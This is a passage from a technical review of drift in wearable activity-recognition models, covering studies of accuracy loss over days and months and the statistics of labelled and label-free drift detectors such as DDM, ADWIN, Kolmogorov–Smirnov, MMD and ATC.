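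| Classifier | First five trials | Five most recent trials | All earlier trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 27.4% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Decision tree | 31.2% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| Neural network | 22.8% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 21.3% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Support vector machine | 27.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

The first two columns differ only in the age of the training data, so harder trials later in the study can't explain the gap between them. The gap became visible after about three days. Averaged over the whole study, it was 14.6 points for the support vector machine but only 3.6 for linear discriminant analysis, which separates movements with straight boundaries based on their average features. The loss from old training data therefore depends partly on the model. Linear discriminant analysis is simpler, so it was probably less able to fit details specific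 to the first day.

Stability came at a price. With recent training data, linear discriminant analysis had a higher error than every other method except nearest neighbour.

Every classifier was most accurate when trained on all the earlier trials. If the signals had drifted steadily away from where they started, the oldest trials should have become misleading. The improvement suggests that older patterns kept recurring, although more training data would also have helped.

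Practice can make the signals more consistent. *User adaptation in long-term, open-loop myoelectric training* (2015) covered eight able-bodied people and two amputees over 11 consecutive days. Classifiers trained on one day and tested on the next made fewer errors as the study went on. The error rate levelled off after four days for the able-bodied participants and after six to nine days for the amputees, although nobody received feedback on their performance.

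The next-day error measures how much signals change overnight, not how much accuracy an unchanged model loses over time. But it suggests that the first day is a poor time to collect training data, because a beginner's movements are the least repeatable. An unchanged model may lose some of its accuracy because the user becomes more skilled at the movements.

### Why a loss can appear overnight and then stop

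Schulte and colleagues used EMG together with motion sensors, so their experiment is closer to activity recognition. Ten young adults walked, climbed stairs, used a ramp, sat down and stood up on days 1, 2, 3 and 7. The researchers refitted the sensors each day. A neural network predicted the next activity from EMG and the motion of the thigh, lower leg and foot. They trained it on half of the first day's data, then compared this frozen version with one they repeatedly retrained using the true labels.

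| Error rate | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5.9% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Retrained with true labels | 5.1% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The frozen model's error rose significantly from day 1 to day 2 but not after that. The retrained model's error didn't change significantly, so the activities hadn't become harder to recognise.

The training and test data came from the same fitting of the sensors on day 1, but from different fittings on all later days. Refitting the sensors could explain the overnight rise without any steady change in the wearer. If each fitting adds its own random shift, day 7 is no more different from day 1 than day 2 is.

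A simple calculation shows the pattern. Let *m*₁ be the average value of a feature on day 1 and *m*_d its average on day *d*. Suppose each fitting shifts the feature by an independent random amount with standard deviation *σ*, while a slow trend adds *c* per day. The expected squared difference from day 1 is then:

E[(*m*_d − *m*₁)²] = 2*σ*² + *c*² · (*d* − 1)²

The first term appears in full on day 2 and stays constant, while the second is negligible at first but grows without limit. With *σ* = 0.02 g and *c* = 0.001 g, for example, the square root of the result, a typical difference from day 1, is 0.028 g on day 2, 0.029 g on day 7, 0.041 g on day 30 and 0.103 g on day 100.

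A one-week study of this wearer would show the model losing accuracy overnight and then levelling off. It would be too short to show the slow trend that brings the typical difference to 0.05 g after about six weeks. In the earlier example of walking and running, a fall of that size more than tripled the error. The plateau in the seven-day experiment therefore rules out a fast trend but not a slow one.

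There is separate evidence that refitting can cause losses this large. Kyranou and colleagues describe an experiment in which moving the electrodes reduced accuracy from 93% to 87% with one set of features and from 90% to 81% with another. Studies usually treat one centimetre as the largest shift likely in everyday use. *A Novel Percutaneous Electrode Implant for Improving Robustness in Advanced Myoelectric Control* attributes the loss over days largely to electrodes shifting when users take a prosthesis off and put it back on.

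But accuracy fell in the 21-day study even with the electrode positions marked. The electrodes may still have been slightly misplaced, or the skin and the person's movements may have changed.

Implanted electrodes are a useful comparison because users don't take them off and put them back on. In *Long-term upper-extremity prosthetic control using regenerative peripheral nerve interfaces*, one participant used the same decoder (the model that turns muscle signals into commands) for 16 months. It distinguished four hand postures, including rest, and its accuracy stayed above 94% up to 604 days after implantation, with no statistically significant decline.

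*Stable, simultaneous and proportional 4-DoF prosthetic hand control via synergy-inspired linear interpolation* reports stable control for up to ten months with implanted electrodes and no retraining. Such studies involve very few people, and implants differ from skin electrodes in other ways besides their fixed position. But the results suggest that muscle signals probably don't always change enough within a few months to make an unchanged model fail.

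### Months and years of daily life

In *Wearable Based Calibration of Contactless In-home Motion Sensors for Physical Activity Monitoring* (Schütz, Saner and colleagues, 2021), infrared motion sensors also stayed in place in the homes of 20 people with an average age of 88. These sensors detect movement in a room but don't measure how vigorous it is. Participants also wore an accelerometer on the upper arm during the day, and the researchers used 14 days of its data to train a model that estimates physical activity from the infrared signals.

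They then left the model unchanged and compared its estimates with the accelerometer for up to 30 weeks. The error showed no statistically significant trend (*p* = 0.262).

Here the accelerometer supplied the reference values, so the result shows how a model for room sensors ages, not a model for accelerometer data. The error showed no significant trend, but with only 20 people, some of whom had much less than 30 weeks of data, a small rise could have gone unnoticed. Still, the study tested the same people in their own homes over several months and found no sign of a rapid loss of accuracy.

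Long-term predictions about mental health have proved much less reliable. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 students at an American university, for ten weeks each year from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year. Models used the previous 28 days of behaviour, such as sleep, steps, location and phone use, to predict whether a student's questionnaire answers indicated at least mild depressive symptoms.

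The researchers tested 18 algorithms, and the table shows balanced accuracy for four of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on students with symptoms and its accuracy on students without them, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Same people, later in the same year | A year left out of training | Same people, different year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules combined by AdaBoost | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
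| Separate models for each sensor, then combined | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.545 |
| Reorder, a neural network | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
| Logistic regression on location and screen use | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.565 |

The model that scored highest when trained and tested within one year did no better than guessing on the same people in another year. The logistic regression did not get worse, but it had been only slightly better than guessing in the first test. As in the mine, scores from the first test were a poor predictor of performance under new conditions.

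The students' daily step count fell by nearly half after the pandemic began. A small random forest trained on data from 100 students identified which of the four years a day's data came from with 91.1% accuracy, even for students who weren't in the training data. The students' behaviour clearly changed, but this doesn't show that its link with depression did. More time at home might have indicated low mood in 2019 and a lockdown in 2020. That would be real drift, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

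The test within a single year was also relatively easy. When two questionnaires were a week apart, their 28-day windows shared 21 days of data. The researchers trained on the first 80% of each student's data and tested on the rest, so the earliest test windows overlapped heavily with the last training windows. Some of the apparent loss between years may therefore reflect how easy the within-year test was, as it did with the random split in the mine.

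The comparison between years reflects more than the ageing of models. Researchers trained models on one year's data and tested them on the other years, so some models were tested on data older than their training data. Some of the first year's labels also came from a different questionnaire.

### When each premise fails

Signals change little or not at all when people and sensors stay in stable conditions. Recognition accuracy in the tunnel fell only slightly over nine months when clothing was controlled, and the same decoder worked with implanted electrodes for over a year. In these cases, elapsed time matters less than whether someone has changed clothes, moved a sensor or replaced a device.

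An unchanged model is most likely to fit only old signals if it was trained on one person in a single session, because its training data covers only one fitting of the sensor. This is less likely when the data covers many fittings. Schulte and colleagues cite an experiment with two amputees in which training on three sessions instead of one reduced the error in a fourth session from 1.45% to 0.60%. By the same reasoning, refitting a watch each morning should reduce accuracy little for a model trained on many people over several days each, since its training data already includes loose straps and slightly turned watches. The model could still fail if the wearer moves the watch to the other wrist and the training data covers only one wrist.

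An unchanged model's accuracy may not keep falling. Reattaching a sensor typically causes an immediate loss that doesn't grow with later reattachments, whereas signals can move further from the training data each month as the wearer ages or an illness worsens. Multiplying an early daily loss by the number of days since release would therefore exaggerate the effect of reattachment, while assuming that the loss has stopped growing could hide a slow decline.

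None of these experiments tested one unchanged accelerometer model on the same wearers for many months, so they don't establish how much accuracy a smartwatch model typically loses in a year. They do make a steady loss of several points a day unlikely for a watch that stays on the same wrist. A developer who sees such a loss should first check for a change in the device, its placement, its software or the test method.

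## Detecting drift when true labels are available

If developers know the true label of each window, they can record a 1 when the frozen model's prediction is wrong and a 0 when it is right. The average of this error stream is the model's error rate. A drift detector raises an alarm when data or errors no longer match a reference period. In an error stream, a lasting rise in errors is hard to distinguish from a short run of errors that occurred by chance.

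### Three ways to raise an alarm

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). DDM repeats these steps after each labelled window:

1. It calculates the error rate *pᵢ* over all *i* windows so far, and its standard deviation, *sᵢ* = √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*i*).
2. If *pᵢ* + *sᵢ* is the lowest sum so far, it records the two values as *p*_min and *s*_min.
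3. If *pᵢ* + *sᵢ* ≥ *p*_min + 2*s*_min, it gives a warning and starts storing windows.
4. If *pᵢ* + *sᵢ* ≥ *p*_min + 3*s*_min, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the lowest point is a 5% error rate over 1,000 windows. The standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the alarm margin of three standard deviations is about 2.1 points. The method adds the current standard deviation to the current error rate, so an error rate of about 6.4% raises the alarm.

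The Page–Hinkley test adds up how far each result lies above the running mean:

*mₜ* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ* − *δ*), with an alarm when *mₜ* − min(*m*) > *λ*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 or 0, *x̄ᵢ* is the mean of the results up to window *i*, *δ* is a small tolerance and min(*m*) is the lowest sum so far. While the error rate is stable, the sum tends to fall by *δ* per window. When errors become more frequent, the sum rises above its minimum.

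ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a history of recent results whose length varies:

1. It adds the newest result to the history.
2. It splits the history at many different points into *n*₀ older and *n*₁ newer results.
3. For each split, it compares the difference between the two error rates with a bound, *ε* = √(ln(4*n*/*q*) / (2*m*)). Here *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁, *m* = 1/(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁), and *q* is the accepted risk of a false alarm.
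4. If any difference exceeds its bound, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest results.

With 1,000 results on each side and *q* = 0.05, the bound is 11 percentage points. It is this wide because it holds for any amount of variation in the results. Right-or-wrong results vary little when errors are rare, so a bound that uses their measured variance *σ*² can be tighter. That bound is *ε* = √(2*σ*² ln(2*n*/*q*)/*m*) + 2 ln(2*n*/*q*)/(3*m*).

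The table shows roughly how many labelled windows each method needs after the error rate jumps from 5% to 15%, if errors arrive at exactly the average rate.

| Detector | Jump after 1,000 windows | Jump after 10,000 windows |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 160 | 450 |
| Page–Hinkley, *δ* = 0.005, *λ* = 50 | 710 | 540 |
| ADWIN, general bound | 1,580 | 730 |
| ADWIN, variance bound | 400 | 280 |

DDM gets slower as its history grows, because thousands of old results dilute the new ones. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter in the MOA textbook, describes this as a drawback. The other two methods get faster, because a longer history gives a more reliable estimate of the old error rate. Settings matter as much as the choice of method. The Page–Hinkley values in the table are the defaults in the software library CapyMOA. Another library, Menelaus, sets *δ* to 0.01 and *λ* to 20 by default. With those settings,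 the same jump after 1,000 windows takes about 250 more windows to detect.

DDM is fast because its margin is narrow, but this is risky with a frozen model. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) notes that DDM assumes the error rate will fall or stay stable as the model learns. A frozen model doesn't learn, so the minimum that DDM records depends partly on chance. For example, a model with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no errors in its first 30 windows. If DDM starts checking then, *p*_min and *s*_min are both zero, and the next error raises an alarm.

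The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), a variant of DDM, counts the windows between errors, which average 20 at a 5% error rate. It adds twice the standard deviation of these gaps to their mean, then divides the sum by the highest value that sum has reached. In the scikit-multiflow documentation for *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, a ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning and a ratio below 0.9 triggers an alarm. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* recommends EDDM over DDM for gradual changes but notes that noise makes it prone to false alarms. Even after 100 errors, chance typically moves the mean gap by about 10%, so a ratio below 0.9 is weak evidence of drift.

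### Why 1,000 windows may count as 53

DDM's formula for the standard deviation treats every window as an independent trial. In many streams this assumption is "patently false", according to MOA. Overlapping windows share readings, and even windows that don't overlap are related because people do the same thing for minutes at a time. If a model mistakes one person's gentle cycling for sitting, that single mistake produces 720 wrong five-second windows in an hour's ride.

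Suppose the results of neighbouring windows have a correlation of *ρ*, which falls to *ρᵈ* for windows *d* places apart. Over a long recording, the variance of the average error is then larger than for independent windows by a factor of:

*κ* = (1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.9, *κ* is 19, so 1,000 windows carry roughly as much information about the error rate as 53 independent ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives a more general formula for averages that put more weight on recent results.

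| 1,000 windows, 5% error | Independent | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of windows | 1,000 | 53 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Three standard deviations | 2.1 points | 9.0 points |

A detector that ignores the correlation between windows still uses the margin of 2.1 points. The measured error rate would exceed the true rate by that much by chance about one time in four, compared with one in 740 if the windows were independent. Reducing the standard deviation of the measured error rate to 0.7 points would take 19,000 labelled windows, or about 26 hours of five-second windows without overlap.

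The correlation between neighbouring results can also understate the problem. Prati and de Faria found a factor of about 21 for one series of results from electricity market records, where the formula based on neighbouring results gave 5. For errors in predicting airline delays, the measured factor was only 1.04. Because the factor varies so much, developers have to estimate it from their own recordings, including the correlation between windows that are far apart.

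Widening the margin reduces false alarms but makes a detector miss more real changes. Prati and de Faria set their detector's threshold on shuffled electricity records, then ran it on records in their original order. It raised an alarm in 99% of runs with no added change. Correcting for correlation cut that rate to between 22% and 25%, but the detector then detected only 9% to 29% of added changes, down from over 90%. Some of the remaining alarms probably reflected real drift in the records.

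Another option is to keep only one window in 22, which lowers the correlation between neighbouring windows from 0.9 to about 0.1. DDM's formula is then roughly right, but only 45 of the 1,000 windows remain and the margin is still nearly 10 points. Thinning the data shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it, whereas adding labels from different days and activities would.

### What the benchmarks found

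In September 2026, Oda compared four detectors on the synthetic streams described earlier, with ten runs for each of four kinds of stream. The rule linking inputs to labels changed in two kinds, only the inputs changed in the third, and nothing changed in the fourth. Oda first used default settings, then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on streams without drift and tested those settings on new streams. The SEA streams in the table had the subtler rule change, after which retraining raised accuracy by only five percentage points.

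| Detector | False alarm rate, default settings | Missed drifts, default settings | Result of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 65% | 5% | Every setting tried gave false alarms |
| EDDM | 100% | Not reported | Every setting tried gave false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | Missed every SEA change |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | Still missed 60% of SEA changes |

DDM at its default settings raised an alarm in 80% of runs on the streams without drift. Page–Hinkley and ADWIN could avoid false alarms on these streams only by missing many changes that lowered accuracy by five points. Even after calibration, they raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, although retraining would hardly have helped.

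Oda's own detector, which compares both signals and labels with a reference period, had no false alarms in 40 runs and missed no drifts. Oda calculates that its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, a million watches would produce about 90,000 false alarms over the length of one run.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran ten detectors at default settings on 16 datasets and got a different ranking. ADWIN found the largest share of drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift.

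DDM looks cautious in one benchmark and unusable in the other partly because it monitored different models. Iovine and colleagues ran DDM on one stream with several models. False alarms were about 238,000 examples apart on average with a simple probabilistic classifier, but only about 1,400 apart with a decision tree that learned from the stream. The two benchmarks also define the false alarm rate differently. Iovine and colleagues divide false alarms by all alarms, after leaving out repeated alarms for the same drift.

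The models in both benchmarks kept learning during the test, unlike the model in a typical watch. Prati and de Faria simulated classifiers with fixed error rates, which are closer to a watch's model. On streams of 1,000 to 3,000 examples without drift, DDM raised a false alarm in 6.5% of runs. Oda's streams were many times longer, which gave DDM more chances to raise one. A developer can get a more relevant false alarm rate by running the model they intend to ship on labelled recordings from a stable period, in their original order.

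### When the mix of activities changes

All of these detectors monitor the overall error rate, so a label shift can trigger them. DDM would soon raise an alarm for the shop assistant in the earlier example. The alarm would correctly signal a drop in accuracy but would not show what caused it.

Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier that correctly labelled 90% of one class and 70% of the other. Changing only how common the classes were raised DDM's chance of an alarm by up to 70 percentage points. Their alternative tracks accuracy for each class separately and updates each figure only when an example of that class arrives. A change in class proportions did not measurably increase its false alarms.

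This approach often misses drift that affects rare activities. In shorter streams, when accuracy on one class fell by 20 percentage points, the detector caught the drop 85% of the time if about 250 examples of that class followed the change, but only 19% of the time if about 25 did. Cycling made up 0.6% of everyday windows in the earlier table, so getting 250 cycling windows would require labeling about 42,000 everyday windows.

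### Where wearable labels come from

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls the delay between an example and its label "infinite" if the label never arrives. Nearly every window of data from a consumer watch goes unlabeled in this way. The few labels that do arrive come mainly from questions to the wearer, clinic visits and a second sensor.

A watch can prompt its wearer to report what they are doing, as the EmoPhone researchers asked students to report their mood. The answers arrive quickly but are few. At five a day, the first 1,000 labels in the worked example would take 200 days to collect, and the 160 that DDM then needed would take another 32.

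The choice of when to ask for labels can also hide drift. Suppose a watch asks "Were you exercising?" only when it detects exercise. If it detects 80 of 100 workouts, the wearer confirms those 80 and is never asked about the other 20. Judged by these labels, the watch would appear to detect every workout, even if the number it detected fell to 50. Asking at random times avoids this problem, but many of the questions would come while the wearer is sitting.

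Clinic staff can observe the wearer directly, so a six-minute walking test provides 72 five-second windows with reliable labels. These windows are highly correlated because they all come from one activity in one corridor. Repeating the test every three months could reveal that the model no longer recognises a patient's walk, but not whether it still separates sitting from standing at home.

A second sensor can supply labels continuously. In the study of older people's homes, an accelerometer on the arm provided reference values for infrared room sensors. Similarly, a phone's satellite positioning could help label a watch's data as cycling or sitting. The reference also has errors, so a fault in it can look like drift in the model. For example, if a model that chooses between two activities is wrong 5% of the time, and the reference is independently wrong 3% of the time, they disagree on 7.7%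 of windows.

### When labels arrive late

Late labels delay detection. Oda's detector needed 1,300 examples to detect a change of rule when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. It raised no false alarms in any of these cases.

Label delays do more harm when drift is faster. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the duration of the drift and treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, 1 as borderline and 2 as unsafe. In the earlier example, a wearer's arm swing became gentler over 50 days. Labels that arrive after 12 days would still roughly match the wearer's current movement, but labels that arrive after 100 days, at a clinic visit, would describe how the wearer walked before the change.

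Delays can also distort the measured accuracy if some labels arrive sooner than others. In one simulated run by Prati and de Faria, positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative ones took five. Based on the labels received so far, the model appeared to find 85.9% of positive cases, but it actually found 71.1%. In 200 runs of another simulation with similar delays, however, the average error in the measured percentage was close to zero, although individual runs still varied by several points.

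Missing labels caused a much larger and more consistent error. When the simulated system checked only 10% of the cases the model flagged as positive and all of the other cases, the measured share of positive cases that the model found was about 43 percentage points too low. Prati and de Faria corrected most of this error by filling in each missing label with the model's probabilities, adjusted to match the labels that had arrived. On real credit card transactions with simulated delays, an error of about 14 points remained after the correction.

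This method is risky for detecting drift because the adjusted probabilities reflect which activity each signal indicated when the latest labels were collected. They can't show that a signal has since come to indicate a different activity. If every label arrives after its window has left the monitoring period, the estimate is based entirely on the model's own predictions.

### Is a late alarm still useful?

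*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* calls monitoring a model's performance "impractical" where labels take a long time to arrive, because the harm has already happened by then. Even with immediate labels, a detector that monitors the error rate can't respond until that rate rises. Lu, Lu and colleagues, in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), point out that such detectors often miss the early stage of drift, when the data has changed but the error rate hasn't.

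How much a detection delay matters depends on how long the change lasts. If labels arrive 30 days late and a detector needs 32 days' worth of them, the alarm comes on day 62. If the change occurred because the wearer moved the watch to the other wrist and wears it there for two years, over 90% of the extra errors are still to come, and a correction could prevent them. If the cause was a limp that healed in six weeks, the alarm comes too late to help.

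A late alarm can also be useful in a large health study. Researchers often analyse recordings long after collecting them, so they can still correct or exclude the affected months before drawing conclusions. ADWIN helps with this because the point where it splits the history gives a rough date for the change.

The objection is strongest when a single error is dangerous, as with a missed fall. Tests that use only the sensor signals don't require waiting for labels, but they can't confirm that accuracy has fallen.

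## Detecting drift without labels

A detector that needs no labels can check every window a watch records, but there is one kind of drift it can never detect. The argument has three steps:

1. A label-free detector receives only the signals and the model's outputs, and a frozen model's outputs depend only on the signals.
2. If *p*(**X**) stays the same while *p*(*y* | **X**) changes, the signals and outputs follow the same distributions as before.
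3. The detector therefore raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had changed.

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example raises its limit for moderate activity from 0.08 g back to 0.10 g. A model trained under the lower limit still labels every minute between the two values as moderate, which is now wrong. If 6% of a patient's minutes fall in that range, the model loses about six percentage points of accuracy, while its inputs, predictions and confidence scores do not change.

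Oda tested a detector of this kind, modelled on D3, which trains a classifier to tell recent examples from older ones. The detector raised an alarm within 1,000 examples when the inputs changed, but missed every change that affected only the rule linking inputs to labels.

Signals can also change without reducing the model's accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that statistical tests on single inputs don't measure the model's performance, so they can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen.

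Much real drift in wearable data also changes the signals. For example, a gentler arm swing lowers the readings and changes what they indicate, so a detector can detect it without labels. Estimating how much accuracy the model has lost is harder. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabelled data is enough to determine a model's accuracy only if some assumption about the drift leaves a single possible *p*(*y* | **X**).

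The shop assistant from the earlier example shows why. Unlabelled data from this wearer would contain 33% nearly still windows, 40% with irregular movement and 27% with a regular swing. Two reasonable assumptions give very different estimates of the frozen rule's accuracy:

| Assumption | What stays the same | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How likely each activity is, given the signal | 83% |
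| Label shift | The mix of signals each activity produces | 45% |

The correct figure is 45%, but it can't be identified from the signals alone. Every method below depends on an assumption of this kind, whether or not its developers state it.

### Comparing old and new signals

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For every possible value, it calculates the share of old windows at or below that value and the share of new windows at or below it. The largest gap between the two shares is *D*. With *n*₁ old and *n*₂ new windows, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when:

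*D* > 1.36 · √((*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁ · *n*₂))

The 5% is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. With 10,000 windows in each sample, or about 14 hours of five-second windows, any gap above 0.019 raises an alarm. In the earlier example of walking and running, a fall of just 0.005 g in both means would produce a gap of that size if the activities were equally common. The model's error would rise from 2.28% to 2.33%, which no wearer would notice.

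With 100 windows on each side, the limit is 0.19. A fall of 0.05 g, which raises the error to 8.0%, produces a gap of about that size, so the test could easily miss it. Whether the test raises an alarm depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the change. The formula also assumes that windows are independent. Neighbouring windows are correlated, so the real false alarm rate on a watch would be well above 5%.

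Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Khaked and colleagues used to compare walking signals, covers all features at once. It starts from a similarity score for each pair of windows:

*k*(**x**, **x′**) = exp(−‖**x** − **x′**‖² / 2*σ*²)

The score is 1 for identical windows, 0.61 for windows a distance *σ* apart and 0.01 at three times that distance. The test then compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between groups:

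MMD² = (average *k* among old windows) + (average *k* among new windows) − 2 · (average *k* between old and new windows)

If the average similarity is 0.70 within each group and 0.60 between them, MMD² is 0.20. MMD² is close to zero if the two groups come from the same distribution. Unlike separate tests on each feature, MMD can detect a change in how features vary together, such as when two axes start to rise and fall in step while each covers the same range as before.

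This takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 windows on each side, one comparison involves about 200 million pairs of windows, and a program usually has to repeat it many times on shuffled data to find how large a difference can arise by chance. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) splits the data into batches and compares these in pairs. With 100 batches of 100 windows on each side, a comparison needs only about 2 million pairs of windows, and a *t*-test on the batch results replaces the shuffling. The *t*-test requires the batches to be independent, but consecutive stretches of one person's day are not independent.

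The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts a feature into bins and compares the share of old data, *oᵢ*, and new data, *nᵢ*, in each bin:

PSI = Σ (*nᵢ* − *oᵢ*) · ln(*nᵢ* / *oᵢ*)

A common practice is to raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2. For the restless wearer described earlier, the counts changed from 643 nearly still, 274 irregular and 83 regular windows to 400, 500 and 100. The resulting PSI of 0.25 raises an alarm, even though retraining on those three kinds of signal could not have improved the frozen rule.

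### False alarms from repeated testing

A developer who monitors 20 independent features, each at the 5% level, gets at least one false alarm in 64% of checks (1 − 0.95²⁰). False alarms also accumulate over time, so a single test run daily at the same level has a 79% chance of producing at least one within 30 days.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. For 20 features, each test runs at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. The correction raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit only from 0.019 to 0.026 with 10,000 windows on each side, but from 0.19 to 0.26 with 100, where the test would probably miss the fall of 0.05 g. Features from the same motion signal usually overlap in what they measure, so the uncorrected risk is below 64% and the correction is stricter than necessary.

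Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over 30 simulated days of monitoring. Each day, five detectors compared a new batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference set. The data came from a census with 14 features per person, not from sensors. The detectors were the three tests above, least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to separate old from new records, as D3 does.

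The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm when nothing had changed. The last column shows how often each detector raised an alarm during a ten-day period in which people's ages gradually rose by 20 years, with 200 records a day.

| Detector | 50 records | 100 records | 200 records | 500 records | Drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
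| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

PSI raised an alarm every day with the smallest batches because its threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for batch size. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 records, just below the threshold, and 0.045 for 200. MMD had few false alarms but never detected the change in age. Singh attributes the missed change to the default kernel settings, which made MMD insensitive to a change in one of 14 features.

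Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms but causes some drift to be missed. The detailed results don't support this, because all three corrected tests had the same number of false alarms with and without the correction at every batch size. Fourteen independent tests at 5% should produce an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, yet the uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one. The "uncorrected" version may already have included a correction. The study is better evidence about batch size than about the effect of correcting for multiple tests.

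False alarm rates would probably be higher for a watch than in Singh's simulation. Singh drew each day's records at random from the reference data, so the simulated days differed only by chance. A wearer's days also differ for ordinary reasons, such as doing different things on a Tuesday and a Saturday.

A Bonferroni correction also requires a fixed number of tests, but monitoring a watch has no planned end. Oda uses an alternative that stays valid however often it runs. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied, with each new example, by a factor that averages no more than 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Oda tracks one score for the inputs and another for the rule linking inputs to labels, so each must reach 40 to keep the combined risk of a false alarm at 5%. Only the input score works without labels. In Oda's tests, this method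 raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect drift than ordinary repeated testing. The 5% limit applies until the first alarm, after which monitoring restarts with a new reference period.

### Monitoring the model's confidence

Changes in the model's outputs are more likely to matter than changes in its inputs, because an alarm based on outputs won't go off for an input shift that leaves every output the same. The simplest measure is mean confidence, the highest softmax score for each window averaged across windows. If it falls from 0.96 to 0.93, the model is classifying more windows with low confidence.

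Mean confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy, however, because neural networks are often overconfident. Developers can adjust the scores to match accuracy on the original data, but Garg and colleagues note that the adjusted scores seldom match accuracy on new kinds of data. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the scores only to rank windows:

1. On labelled data from before release, it finds a threshold *t* such that the share of windows with confidence below *t* equals the model's error rate.
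2. On new, unlabelled data, it reports the share of windows below *t* as the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 test windows, and exactly 100 of its predictions score below 0.70. The threshold is then 0.70, even if some of those 100 predictions were right and some more confident ones were wrong. If 180 of the next 1,000 windows score below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Garg and colleagues also tried replacing the highest softmax score with entropy, which uses all the softmax scores. On image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

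ATC assumes that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same on average. This assumption fails for the clinic's new limit because the model's confidence doesn't change. It can also fail when a watch is worn the wrong way round, because the model may confidently mistake one posture for another. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) applies ATC to motion-sensor models and finds it far more reliable once software has corrected the sensor's axes.

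An earlier method, *DAPPER* (2021), was designed for mobile sensing and estimates a model's accuracy after it has adapted to a new user. According to Tang, it relies on the mutual information between the model's inputs and outputs, which is high when individual predictions are confident and the predictions as a whole are varied. A model that confidently labels every window "sitting" would have high mean confidence but low mutual information, even if the labels were correct because the wearer sat all day. On four real-world sensing datasets, *DAPPER* was more accurate than the estimators its developers compared it with.

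Another approach treats the model's most confident predictions as true labels. Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, train a helper model on the original data, continue training it on these "pseudo-labels", and signal that retraining is needed if its F1 scores differ greatly between the two stages. On radio data for locating devices and finding faulty links, this method and a related one outperformed ADWIN and DDM. They describe their detectors as suitable for any type of drift, but all the drift in their tests came from new categories, which changed the signals. Pseudo-labels come from the frozen model, so they can't reveal that a familiar signal now corresponds to a different label.

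### Checking each activity separately

Label shift changes the overall distribution of signals, so it can trigger the tests on inputs. Bashir, Petrovski and Doolan (2017), in *A Framework for Unsupervised Change Detection in Activity Recognition*, partly avoid this problem by monitoring each predicted activity separately. Their method, UDetect, adapts the control charts that factories use to check whether a machine is still working normally:

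1. It groups windows that the model has given the same label into batches.
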